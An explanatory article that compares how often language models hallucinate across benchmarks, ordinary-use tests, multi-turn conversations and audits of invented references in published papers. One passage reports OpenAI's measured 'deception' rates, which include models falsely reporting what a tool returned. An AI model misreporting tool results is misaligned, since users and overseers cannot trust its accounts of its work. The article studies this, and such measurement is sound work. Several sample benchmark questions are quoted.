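Web search did not always make models more reliable. When Zhao and colleagues switched it off, three of the four models that had it did worse, but Sonar Large did better. In 44% of the 119 unsupported claims by the two Command R models, the model had retrieved the right text but departed from it. Irrelevant search results caused only 4%.

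All these models are obsolete, and so are their rates. The gap between famous and obscure subjects has held up better, since it also appeared in the biographies of FActScore and the court cases of Dahl and colleagues. The test's main limit is that users did not ask for these paragraphs. Someone who mentions a camera may want help with one setting, and a model that correctly states the camera's release date may still get that setting wrong.

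### Ordinary conversations

Only the company that runs a chatbot can see everything its users ask. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the safety tests of GPT-5.2, has newer results from OpenAI's test on prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations, again with one rate for claims and one for answers. Aigazine, a news site, gives these figures from the card:

| Model | Claims that are wrong | Answers with a major error |
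|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These figures appear to be for models with web search. According to Mashable's report on the card, OpenAI found average rates of 16.8%, 12.7% and 10.9% for the same three models without it. Those rates are probably also the share of answers with a major error. At a rate of 5.8%, a person who reads 20 answers has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one major error, if the errors are independent.

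The share of claims and the share of answers that contain hallucinations are easy to confuse in headlines. OpenAI also sorted the prompts by topic and reported hallucination rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. These are almost certainly shares of claims, because the share of answers was several times higher overall. The figure for law is consistent with the rates of 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools, because those are shares of whole answers to deliberately difficult questions.

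OpenAI described the same improvement in two ways. In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, it reported 30% fewer answers with errors than GPT-5.1, while in the system card it called the new model "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. The two statements are compatible because a fall from 8.8% to 5.8% removes about a third of the answers with errors, but that is only three answers in a hundred.

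Rates from different documents are harder to compare. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the GPT-5 launch chart discussed earlier, gives rates for GPT-5 Thinking of 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers. A few months later, the figures for a model of the same name were 1.1% and 7.3%, so the rate for claims had fallen while the rate for answers had risen. OpenAI may have tested a later version of the model, used other prompts or changed the judge, and longer answers could also widen the gap between the two rates. It is therefore safer to compare models within one chart than across two. In the older chart, GPT-4o, until then the usual ChatGPT model, made a major error in 20.6% of answers even with browsing.

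The GPT-5.2 card also shows the effect of selecting prompts, though for a broader kind of failure that OpenAI calls deception. This includes invented facts and citations, but also false reports about what a tool returned. In ordinary traffic, GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time. On prompts like those that had led to deception before, the rate was 5.4%. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the two rates were 7.7% and 11.8%. Selection multiplied the rate by more than three for GPT-5.2 and by about one and a half for GPT-5.1, so no standard factor can convert a rate on filtered questions into an everyday rate.

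OpenAI also tested how models respond when a user forgets an attachment, by removing the images from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking still gave an answer 88.8% of the time when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, and 54% of the time when the instructions were looser. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered about 34% of the time in both cases. The newer model was thus much worse on this kind of faulty request, although its average on ordinary traffic had improved.

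### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI has also tested its 2026 models on conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures, the share of answers with any error and the share that repeat the error the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was largest at settings that give the model very little time to reason.

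OpenAI warns that it expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in production. The comparison between models may also be biased. If some of the flagged conversations came from Sol's own users, the set contains questions that Sol is known to have failed on, much as HaluEval-Wild contains questions that Alpaca failed on. A new model that is only as good as Sol could then score better, because it fails on different questions. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from its "prior models", so the size of this effect is unclear.

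Users also flag only the errors they notice. A football fan will notice a wrong date for last week's match, but users will usually miss a made-up detail about a court case they don't know. The flagged set therefore probably contains too few of the errors that are hardest to spot.

The size of an improvement also varies with the questions. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that collects public claims, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, but 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. Both figures are relative reductions, so a fall of 52.5% could mean a drop from 10% of claims to 4.75%, or from 1% to 0.475%.

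### The same question every day

Most of these tests score one answer per question, but a user who asks again tomorrow may get a different one. To measure this, Full Fact, an independent British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. The questions range from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

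Fact-checkers compared the answers with their own and judged them on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the project's home page, defines a consistent chatbot as one that gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

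On many of the questions the chatbots were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. The recurring faults were less dramatic:

- **Old information.** Chatbots presented a figure or policy as current after it had changed.
- **The wrong part of the country.** Rules often differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Several chatbots gave a rule from one of them as if it applied everywhere.
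- **Changing answers.** Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

Fan and colleagues would not count the first fault as hallucination. The distinction makes no difference to a person who claims a benefit under last year's rules, so Full Fact is right to score the fault. The second fault resembles the jurisdiction errors in the legal tests.

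A chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next because it picks its words partly at random, its search tool finds different pages, or the company updates the model without much notice. One correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot is reliable on that question. If it answers wrongly on one day in seven, a test on a single day has an 86% chance of missing the problem. Checking whether repeated answers are consistent, as HaluEval's filter does, can also miss errors, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every day.

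Ten weeks of daily testing produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but to only 22 questions, which Full Fact chose and which mostly concern British public life. The choice of questions affects the results here too. In a trial earlier in 2026, chatbots made dozens of major errors when Full Fact asked them to assess false claims. Claims that need a fact-checker are often recent and designed to mislead. Full Fact had already found that Grok wrongly identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage from Tel Aviv.

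### Which rate answers which question?

| How the questions were chosen | Result | What the result can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use | GPT-5.2 Thinking: a major error in 5.8% of answers | How often will a typical user meet a serious error? |
| Names from real conversations | GPT-4o: 92.3% of claims supported | How well does a model know the things people bring up? |
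| Prompts on which ChatGPT's answers varied (HaluEval) | ChatGPT: 19.5% of answers hallucinated | What do hallucinations look like where they are common? |
| Real questions that a weaker model failed (HaluEval-Wild) | GPT-4 Turbo: 18.6% of answers failed | Which kinds of request cause trouble, and for which models? |
| Conversations that users flagged | GPT-6 Astra: fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol | Has a new model stopped making the mistakes that people complained about? |
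| A fixed list, asked daily | Mostly accurate, with some outdated or changing answers | Does the answer depend on the day? |

HaluEval's 19.5% and GPT-4 Turbo's 18.6% cannot be compared directly, because the two teams filtered their questions differently and counted different things as failures.

The error rate on ordinary traffic is the most relevant one for someone deciding how much to trust a chatbot in daily life, but it averages over everyone's questions. People who mostly ask about small companies and little-known people should expect more errors than average, and those who mostly ask for rewritten emails should expect fewer. OpenAI also chooses the prompts, runs the test and picks the judge model, and Full Fact argues that AI companies should not evaluate their own work. Outside researchers could get closer to an error rate for ordinary use by drawing whole questions at random from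 a public collection such as WildChat, although its users may not be typical.

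## What happens to accuracy over a conversation?

Most of the tests so far score single answers, but people often ask a chatbot several questions in a row. At each turn, the model receives the whole conversation up to that point, including its own earlier answers, and continues from it. Nothing in the text marks which statements in those answers are true and which are false.

A conversation allows errors that can't occur with a single question. A model may contradict something it wrote before, or lose track of what the user said, for example by suggesting amoxicillin to someone who mentioned a penicillin allergy five messages earlier. Both are faithfulness errors. A model may also build on its own false statement. Something like this happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, where ChatGPT invented cases and later wrote opinions for them.

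### Early benchmarks for dialogue

Two detection benchmarks from 2024 use whole dialogues. The first, *DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), contains conversations that language models produced on a range of subjects, in which people labelled the hallucinations by hand. The labels cover false facts as well as incoherence and self-contradiction, which earlier benchmarks often ignored.

*HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used a language model for the labelling, which made a much larger benchmark possible. It has 146,856 samples from 4,094 dialogues, taken from an existing collection in which one speaker wants information and the other answers from a background text. Five models each wrote a reply at 18,357 points in these dialogues, and GPT-4 labelled 24% of the replies as hallucinated. GPT-4 also wrote two deliberately bad replies for each point, one with a factuality error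 and one with a faithfulness error. The remaining samples are the original good replies.

The best general model, a version of GPT-4, labelled 82% of the test samples correctly, whereas a program that never reported a hallucination would have scored about 60%. The team's own model, trained on HalluDial data, reached 86%. The version of GPT-4 that had labelled the natural replies and written the bad ones scored only 80% on the test. It had a good reply for comparison while labelling, which probably explains much of the difference, but the result is still a reason to treat the labels with some caution.

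HalluDial can't show how accuracy changes over a conversation. Each model adds one reply to a history that someone else wrote, so its reply never builds on its own earlier mistakes.

Fan and colleagues mention two further benchmarks from 2025. FineDialFact again tests whether models can spot hallucinations in dialogues that people have annotated. KnowMT-Bench has models answer over several turns, then checks whether the answer contradicts a reference answer or omits facts that it must contain. A reference answer makes grading easier, but someone has to write it in advance, which is difficult if the conversation is open-ended. MHB, a specialist benchmark by Lu, Liu and colleagues, includes medical dialogues of several turns.

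### How HalluHard works

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests models in open-ended conversations, each starting with one of 950 questions in four fields. To make the answers possible to check, it requires the model to cite a source for its factual claims, and the checker starts from the citation.

| Field | Questions | Where they come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
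| Law | 250 | Magesh and colleagues' test of legal tools, plus 50 modelled on past California bar exams | Can a witness testify that a mechanic accused of assault had spoken, the night before, of leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away? |
| Research | 250 | Abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them little cited and half with more than 1,000 citations | How do survival analysis methods handle censored observations? |
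| Medicine | 250 | Clinical guidelines that were public before 2023 | What role do protein kinase inhibitors play in treating cancer? |
| Code | 200 | The method of an earlier study of invented software packages | Which five Scala libraries implement a gossip protocol for synchronising a cluster? |

GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions, and experts in each field reviewed the full set. A second language model then plays the user. After each of the first two answers, it reads the conversation so far and writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources. For legal questions, each sentence that relies on an authority must end with a citation.

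An example on HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, shows how an error can go uncorrected. The user asks what it means for a language model to hallucinate, then asks for a simple benchmark. The model recommends SimpleQA and wrongly adds that it covers time-sensitive knowledge. The user doesn't correct this, but calls the benchmark rather simplistic and asks about longer answers. The false statement stays in the conversation, which the model processes again before each later answer.

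For law, research and medicine, a language model first extracts the claims that cite a source. The checker searches the web for up to five rounds, opening a few pages or PDFs in each, and picks out the passages most relevant to the claim. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Checking everything would be expensive, so the researchers used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of these three fields and took five claims from each answer. That gives at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. They ran all 200 coding conversations, so the published rates are based on 500 conversations per model.

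Code needs a different method. A function that looks invented may be defined a few lines earlier, so the checker has to read the whole answer. It looks for three things:

1. an instruction to install a package that does not exist, such as the made-up `pandas-pro`
2. an attempt to import something that does not exist, such as `dataframe` from the real package NumPy
3. a call to a function or option that does not exist, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`

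One such error marks the whole answer as hallucinated. HalluHard therefore reports the share of answers that are hallucinated for code, and the share of claims for the other three fields.

### What a rate of 60% means

Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60%. A true statement with a bad citation also counts as a hallucination, so the share of false statements may be lower. The table applies the rules to some made-up answers about SimpleQA, which actually has 4,326 questions.

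| Claim | Citation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA has 4,326 questions | The SimpleQA paper | Passes |
| SimpleQA has 4,326 questions | The FActScore paper, which came out earlier | Hallucination |
| SimpleQA has 4,326 questions | The SimpleQA paper, with the wrong year | Hallucination |
| SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge | The SimpleQA paper | Hallucination |
| SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge | None | Not checked |

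Only the last two claims are false, and one of them escapes the count.

Under these rules, a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. In one case, the checker rejected a reference because it gave the article's last page as 644, while the publisher gave it as 645. A model that answers from memory has to get all these details right, and a paper's publication details are often niche facts themselves. A good lawyer who knew exactly why the mechanic's remark might be admissible would still struggle to cite an authority for every sentence without looking anything up.

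The rate can also miss false statements. It leaves out claims without a citation, as the table shows, and it doesn't count a false claim as a hallucination if the cited source makes the same mistake. The share of statements that are false could therefore be higher or lower than HalluHard's rate, which measures how often a reader who follows a citation won't find support for the claim.

This helps to explain why the GPT-5 family's error rate averages between 65% and 85% on HalluHard without browsing but can be as low as about 1% on LongFact. HalluHard's topics are also less well documented. Its rate is more relevant to a researcher who will copy the references into a paper, but much too pessimistic for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right.

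### Results without web search

The next table gives the closed-book results for 13 models, averaged over the three answers in each conversation. "Thinking" marks a model's reasoning version.

| Model | Average | Code | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
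| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 37.2% | 51.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
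| DeepSeek Chat | 75.8% | 67.8% | 56.4% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 thinking | 80.1% | 61.8% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

Larger and newer models generally did better. The hallucination rate in law fell by about 25 points from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5. In medicine it fell by less than three points, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini. The newer GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 by 20 points in medicine, so OpenAI's changes between the two versions mattered more in that field than size did.

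The averages mix claim-level and response-level rates, so they need careful reading. GPT-5.2-thinking's 33.5% in law is the share of claims that failed, while its 32.2% in code is the share of answers with any error at all. If the failed claims in law were spread at random, about 87% of answers with five checked claims would contain at least one failed claim. By that measure, the model is far more reliable in code than in law, although the two reported rates are similar.

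In coding tasks, hallucination rates varied by programming language. GPT-5 hallucinated in 29% of its Python answers and 62% of its answers about Elixir, a much less common language. DeepSeek Chat's rates were 49% and 83%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a narrower range, from 20% in Python to 30% in R. Fan and colleagues see this as another sign that models make more up when the facts are niche. Models also invented function calls more often than packages. The researchers suspect this is because package names appear all over the web, while the details of their functions appear mainly in documentation.

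*Temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can be ruled out as a cause because changing it made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1.

These models all came out between August and December 2025, and every company's rates would probably be different today. The leaderboard on the HalluHard website describes the same 950 opening questions and three rounds, so the question set behind the table is still in use. The site lists Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both with web search, as the strongest configurations, with hallucination rates of about 30%. That figure is right for Claude but too low for GPT-5.2, which averages 38% with search in the paper.

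### Do models get worse as the conversation goes on?

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose over the three answers. In code it fell.

Fan and colleagues think the rise comes from *self-conditioning*, in which the model processes its earlier mistakes as part of the conversation and builds on them. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references in the first answers to research questions reappeared later.

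| Model | Wrong references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Models do repeat their own wrong references, so a user who spots one would be wise to start a new conversation, which won't contain it. The percentages vary a lot, partly because some models made many more mistakes than others. DeepSeek Reasoner has the lowest percentage and by far the most wrong references.

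I doubt that copying explains much of the rise, though.

 

Each model repeated between 10 and 34 references, and its second and third answers together supplied up to 1,000 checked claims. If each repeated reference supported one claim in both later answers, the copies would account for about 7% of those claims for GPT-5.2 and 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most claims on research questions failed anyway, so some of the copied references only replaced others that would also have failed. An early mistake can also do harm without its citation reappearing, for instance if the model finds a new source for the same false idea, and the count doesn't include such cases.

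The questions themselves may be a bigger cause. In law, the model that plays the user is told to ask specific follow-ups about precedents, cases or principles. Answering the opening question about the mechanic takes only a general rule of evidence, but a follow-up might be about how particular courts have applied that rule, which requires much more obscure facts. The follow-ups are also based on the tested model's own answers, so a model that invents a case may then have to answer a question about it.

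A fair test of whether length alone makes a model less accurate would ask the model the same follow-up question twice, once in the conversation and once on its own with the necessary background. Without that comparison, the rise in errors is a reason to trust later answers in this kind of conversation less, but it doesn't show that length alone is the cause. The conversations also had only three answers, so the results don't show whether the error rate would keep rising over thirty.

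The coding results fit the idea that the type of question matters. Coding conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or explaining why a query is slow. Fan and colleagues suggest that the narrower tasks give the model fewer chances to make things up. The scoring may add to the effect, because a single wrong call fails the whole answer, and an answer that fixes one function probably contains fewer calls.

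### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from law, where the rate fell by 13 points, while in medicine it rose slightly. With reasoning, both models did worse in Python but better in the other three programming languages. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

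The researchers also varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Claims checked | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
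| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2's results changed a lot with a little reasoning, then only slightly and unevenly with more. The higher rate at medium effort may be partly due to chance. The 1,472 claims come from only 100 conversations, and claims in the same conversation are likely to fail together, so they are less informative than the same number of independent claims would be.

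Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which creates more opportunities for error. But extra claims raise the error rate per claim only if they are wrong more often than the others. Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed between low and high effort, though the number of failed claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651 because the answers contained more claims to check. A lawyer reading the longer answers would find more supported claims and also more citations that don't hold up.

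## Do cited sources support the answer, and how much does web search help?

A citation lets readers check a claim, but few do, as Xu, Qiu and colleagues note in *GhostCite* (2026). A model can therefore make a false claim look well founded by adding a citation.

Fan and colleagues use a false claim about SimpleQA as an example. The claim is a content failure because the cited paper exists but doesn't support it. If the model had cited a nonexistent paper for the same claim, that would have been a reference failure too.

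As with court cases, checking whether a source exists is easier than checking whether it supports a claim. On about 120 claims, HalluHard's judge model matched human annotators 97% of the time on whether the reference existed, but only 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions.

### How models invent references

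*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) divides reference failures into papers that do not exist and real papers cited with wrong details, such as the authors or the year. Some references mix the two. One paper at a 2025 conference on language processing cites a nonexistent article about AI for language learning. The citation gives a real journal, a volume and page numbers, but its link leads to a paper about a text encoder called Canine.

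A model without search writes a reference the same way it writes any other text. According to Xu and colleagues, it combines real author names, likely titles and prestigious journals or conferences. The references can be wrong even when the person using the model knows exactly which papers to cite. In July 2026, the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, its authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identification numbers to turn into formatted references, and most of the dozen or so references it returned could not be found in public databases. A PubMed number contains no title or author, so a tool that doesn't look up these details has to invent them.

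*ArxEval* (Sinha, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 15 small open models know scientific papers. It has two tasks and uses 528 titles from 176 subject categories of arXiv, a repository of research papers.

In the first task, the researchers shuffled the words of a paper's title and asked the model to describe the paper. "Hydrodynamic obstruction to bubble expansion", for example, became "Hydrodynamic bubble to obstruction expansion". A program then scored how close the answer was in meaning to the paper's real abstract, with 1 being a perfect match. The models averaged between 0.48 and 0.59. These scores are weak evidence about hallucination, because a general paragraph about expanding bubbles would resemble the abstract even if it said nothing true about the paper.

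In the second, more informative task, the researchers mixed the words of two unrelated titles and asked the model for only the titles and DOIs of two related papers. They looked up every DOI in four databases and compared the registered title with the one the model had given. About 500 of the roughly 2,200 DOIs existed, but none belonged to the paper the model had named. DOIs follow regular patterns, so a made-up one will sometimes match an unrelated paper. A checker that only tests whether a DOI works would have passed nearly a quarter of these references.

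Sinha, Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that the smaller models often did better than the larger ones, but the evidence is weak. Qwen2.5 7B gave 172 DOIs, of which 41% existed. None of the 14B version's DOIs existed, but it gave only four. Giving few DOIs is better when a model doesn't know them, and the percentage doesn't measure this. The rates also don't apply to ordinary requests, because hardly anyone would ask for papers related to a scrambled mixture of two titles.

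Xu and colleagues used more natural requests. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and collected 375,440 references. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst.

### False references in published papers

Authors can remove invented references before they publish, so the rates at which models invent them don't show how many reach readers. Several teams have tried to count them in published papers. Most use a program to extract the reference lists and look up each title in databases, then have people check the titles it can't find.

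Xu and colleagues did this for eight conferences on AI and computer security. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers the language-processing conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses references in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, after the company GPTZero had flagged the references and its staff had checked them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education.

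| Audit | Papers checked | Papers with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from 2020–2025 | 604 (1.1%), rising to 1.6% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from 2024–2025 | 295 (1.7%), rising from 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 from 2025 | 53 (1.1%) |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers | 14, mostly from one 2026 conference, where the rate was 2.3% |

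The share of references that are false is far smaller than the share of papers with at least one false reference. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid references out of 2.2 million, or about one in 3,000. Three to five expert reviewers read each NeurIPS paper, but they missed all 100 of the false references that GPTZero found. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, which may help explain this.

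Not all of these references come from AI. In Xu and colleagues' data, 0.9% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid reference, and most of those years came before chatbots were widely used. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author may copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a chatbot. They therefore advise against punishing authors on this evidence alone.

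Human checking is essential because false references are rare and programs often fail to find real ones. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 references, but only 29% were invalid, and 16 people took about a month to check them. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, and people confirmed a false reference in only a tenth of them. That share was 5% for papers with one flagged reference and 77% for those with four or more, so a journal with little time could start with papers that have several flagged references.

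*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows that an audit can greatly overstate how many references are invented. Its first version reported that 17% of the references in surveys of language models were invented, but a reanalysis using the source files of 50 surveys found a rate of about 0.14%. Almost all of the first figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the references.

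In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and counted those whose titles they could not find in three large databases. The share of references they could not find was stable until late 2022 and then rose. They treat the earlier share as ordinary error and the increase above it as invented references, without judging references individually.

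By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (a biology archive), 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, so the problem extends beyond a few careless authors.

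This method works only if the ordinary error rate would otherwise have stayed the same. If authors also began to cite more material that the databases don't cover, the excess would include those references. That is less likely to be the main cause, because papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more untraceable references. The method could also miss some false references, because it doesn't count references that give a real title with the wrong authors or year.

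The invented references tended to credit well-known researchers, which makes them look more believable. The named authors who were real people had published 69% more papers on average than those named in comparable real references. Journals caught few of the invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers to publication and found that 85% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

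Another audit of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet*, gives a much lower figure. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the audit, described it in an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. His team screened 2.47 million papers with a program that included a language model, and independent reviewers checked the results. Invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 per 10,000 in early 2026. The papers in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27% equals nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, more than twenty times the audit's early 2026 figure.

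The estimates probably differ because the teams counted different things. Topaz's team counted only references it could classify as fabricated and excluded typing errors and shortened titles, so it may have missed many fabrications. Zhao, Wang and colleagues counted every untraceable title above the earlier level, whatever the reason. Both audits show a steep rise, but the true number of fabricated references in medical papers is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

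Topaz found more invented references in review articles than in other papers (16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000). This matters because clinical guidelines draw on reviews. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted.

### What web search changes

Search should prevent most invented references, because the model can copy the details from a page it has just found. Fan and colleagues ran two of their models on HalluHard with and without search. The table shows the hallucination rate without search, then the rate with it.

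| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Code | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by a little over a quarter. Claude's rate was higher than GPT-5.2's without search but lower with it.

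For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. Reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

Many claims fail both checks because they cite a paper that doesn't exist and so can't support them. The share of claims that correctly cite a real source but misreport what it says is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate.

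| Research questions | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported claim | Passes both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search gave GPT-5.2 many more correct references, but the share of claims attached to them that were unsupported (middle column) barely changed, at about half. A user who confirms that a cited paper exists therefore learns very little about whether the claim is true.

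### Why models misreport the pages they find

Fan and colleagues' main explanation is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model may see only the title, the abstract or a few lines in the search results, and then fill in the details itself.

Some of Claude's advantage may come from citing easier sources rather than from reporting them more carefully. It cited far more encyclopedia-style pages, which are easier to open and state their facts more plainly, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia pages suit a student who wants a correct explanation, but a researcher who needs the original study would have to look further.

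Unread PDFs can't be the whole explanation. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested had the text of the cases in their databases, yet most hallucinations from Westlaw's tool still involved faulty reasoning from its sources.

With search, GPT-5.2 did about two percentage points worse in law and Claude about three points worse in code, but differences this small could be chance given the number of claims and answers checked. Of the 20 additional coding answers that Claude got wrong with search, 13 were in Elixir, the least common of the four languages. GPT-5.2 improved with search in all four languages, and its hallucination rate in Python fell from 30% to 11%.

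Fan and colleagues don't explain the result in law. Search may lead a model to summarise less familiar cases instead of citing leading ones that it can recall well. The strict check on references may also contribute, because a model that has found a case online may include more details that can be wrong.

The comparison covers only these two models. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open models had no built-in search. Both companies have released newer models since, and a tool that can read PDFs could considerably change the results for research questions.

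### Short questions and everyday use

Search helps most with single facts, such as those in SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered about 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, and Fan and colleagues cite a score of 90% for a version of the model with search. On LongFact, the GPT-5 models made so few errors without search that there was almost nothing left to improve.

OpenAI's results on prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT conversations fall between these extremes. If the rates with and without browsing both count answers with a major error, browsing reduced the share of faulty answers by about 57% for GPT-5 Thinking, 31% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The reduction was larger for GPT-5.2 than for the older GPT-5.1, so search doesn't simply become less useful as models' memory improves.

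Google's FACTS suite also tests search separately. The next table repeats the scores for memory and supplied documents given earlier and adds the search scores from the suite's launch in December 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*.

| Model | From memory | With search | With a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
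| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |

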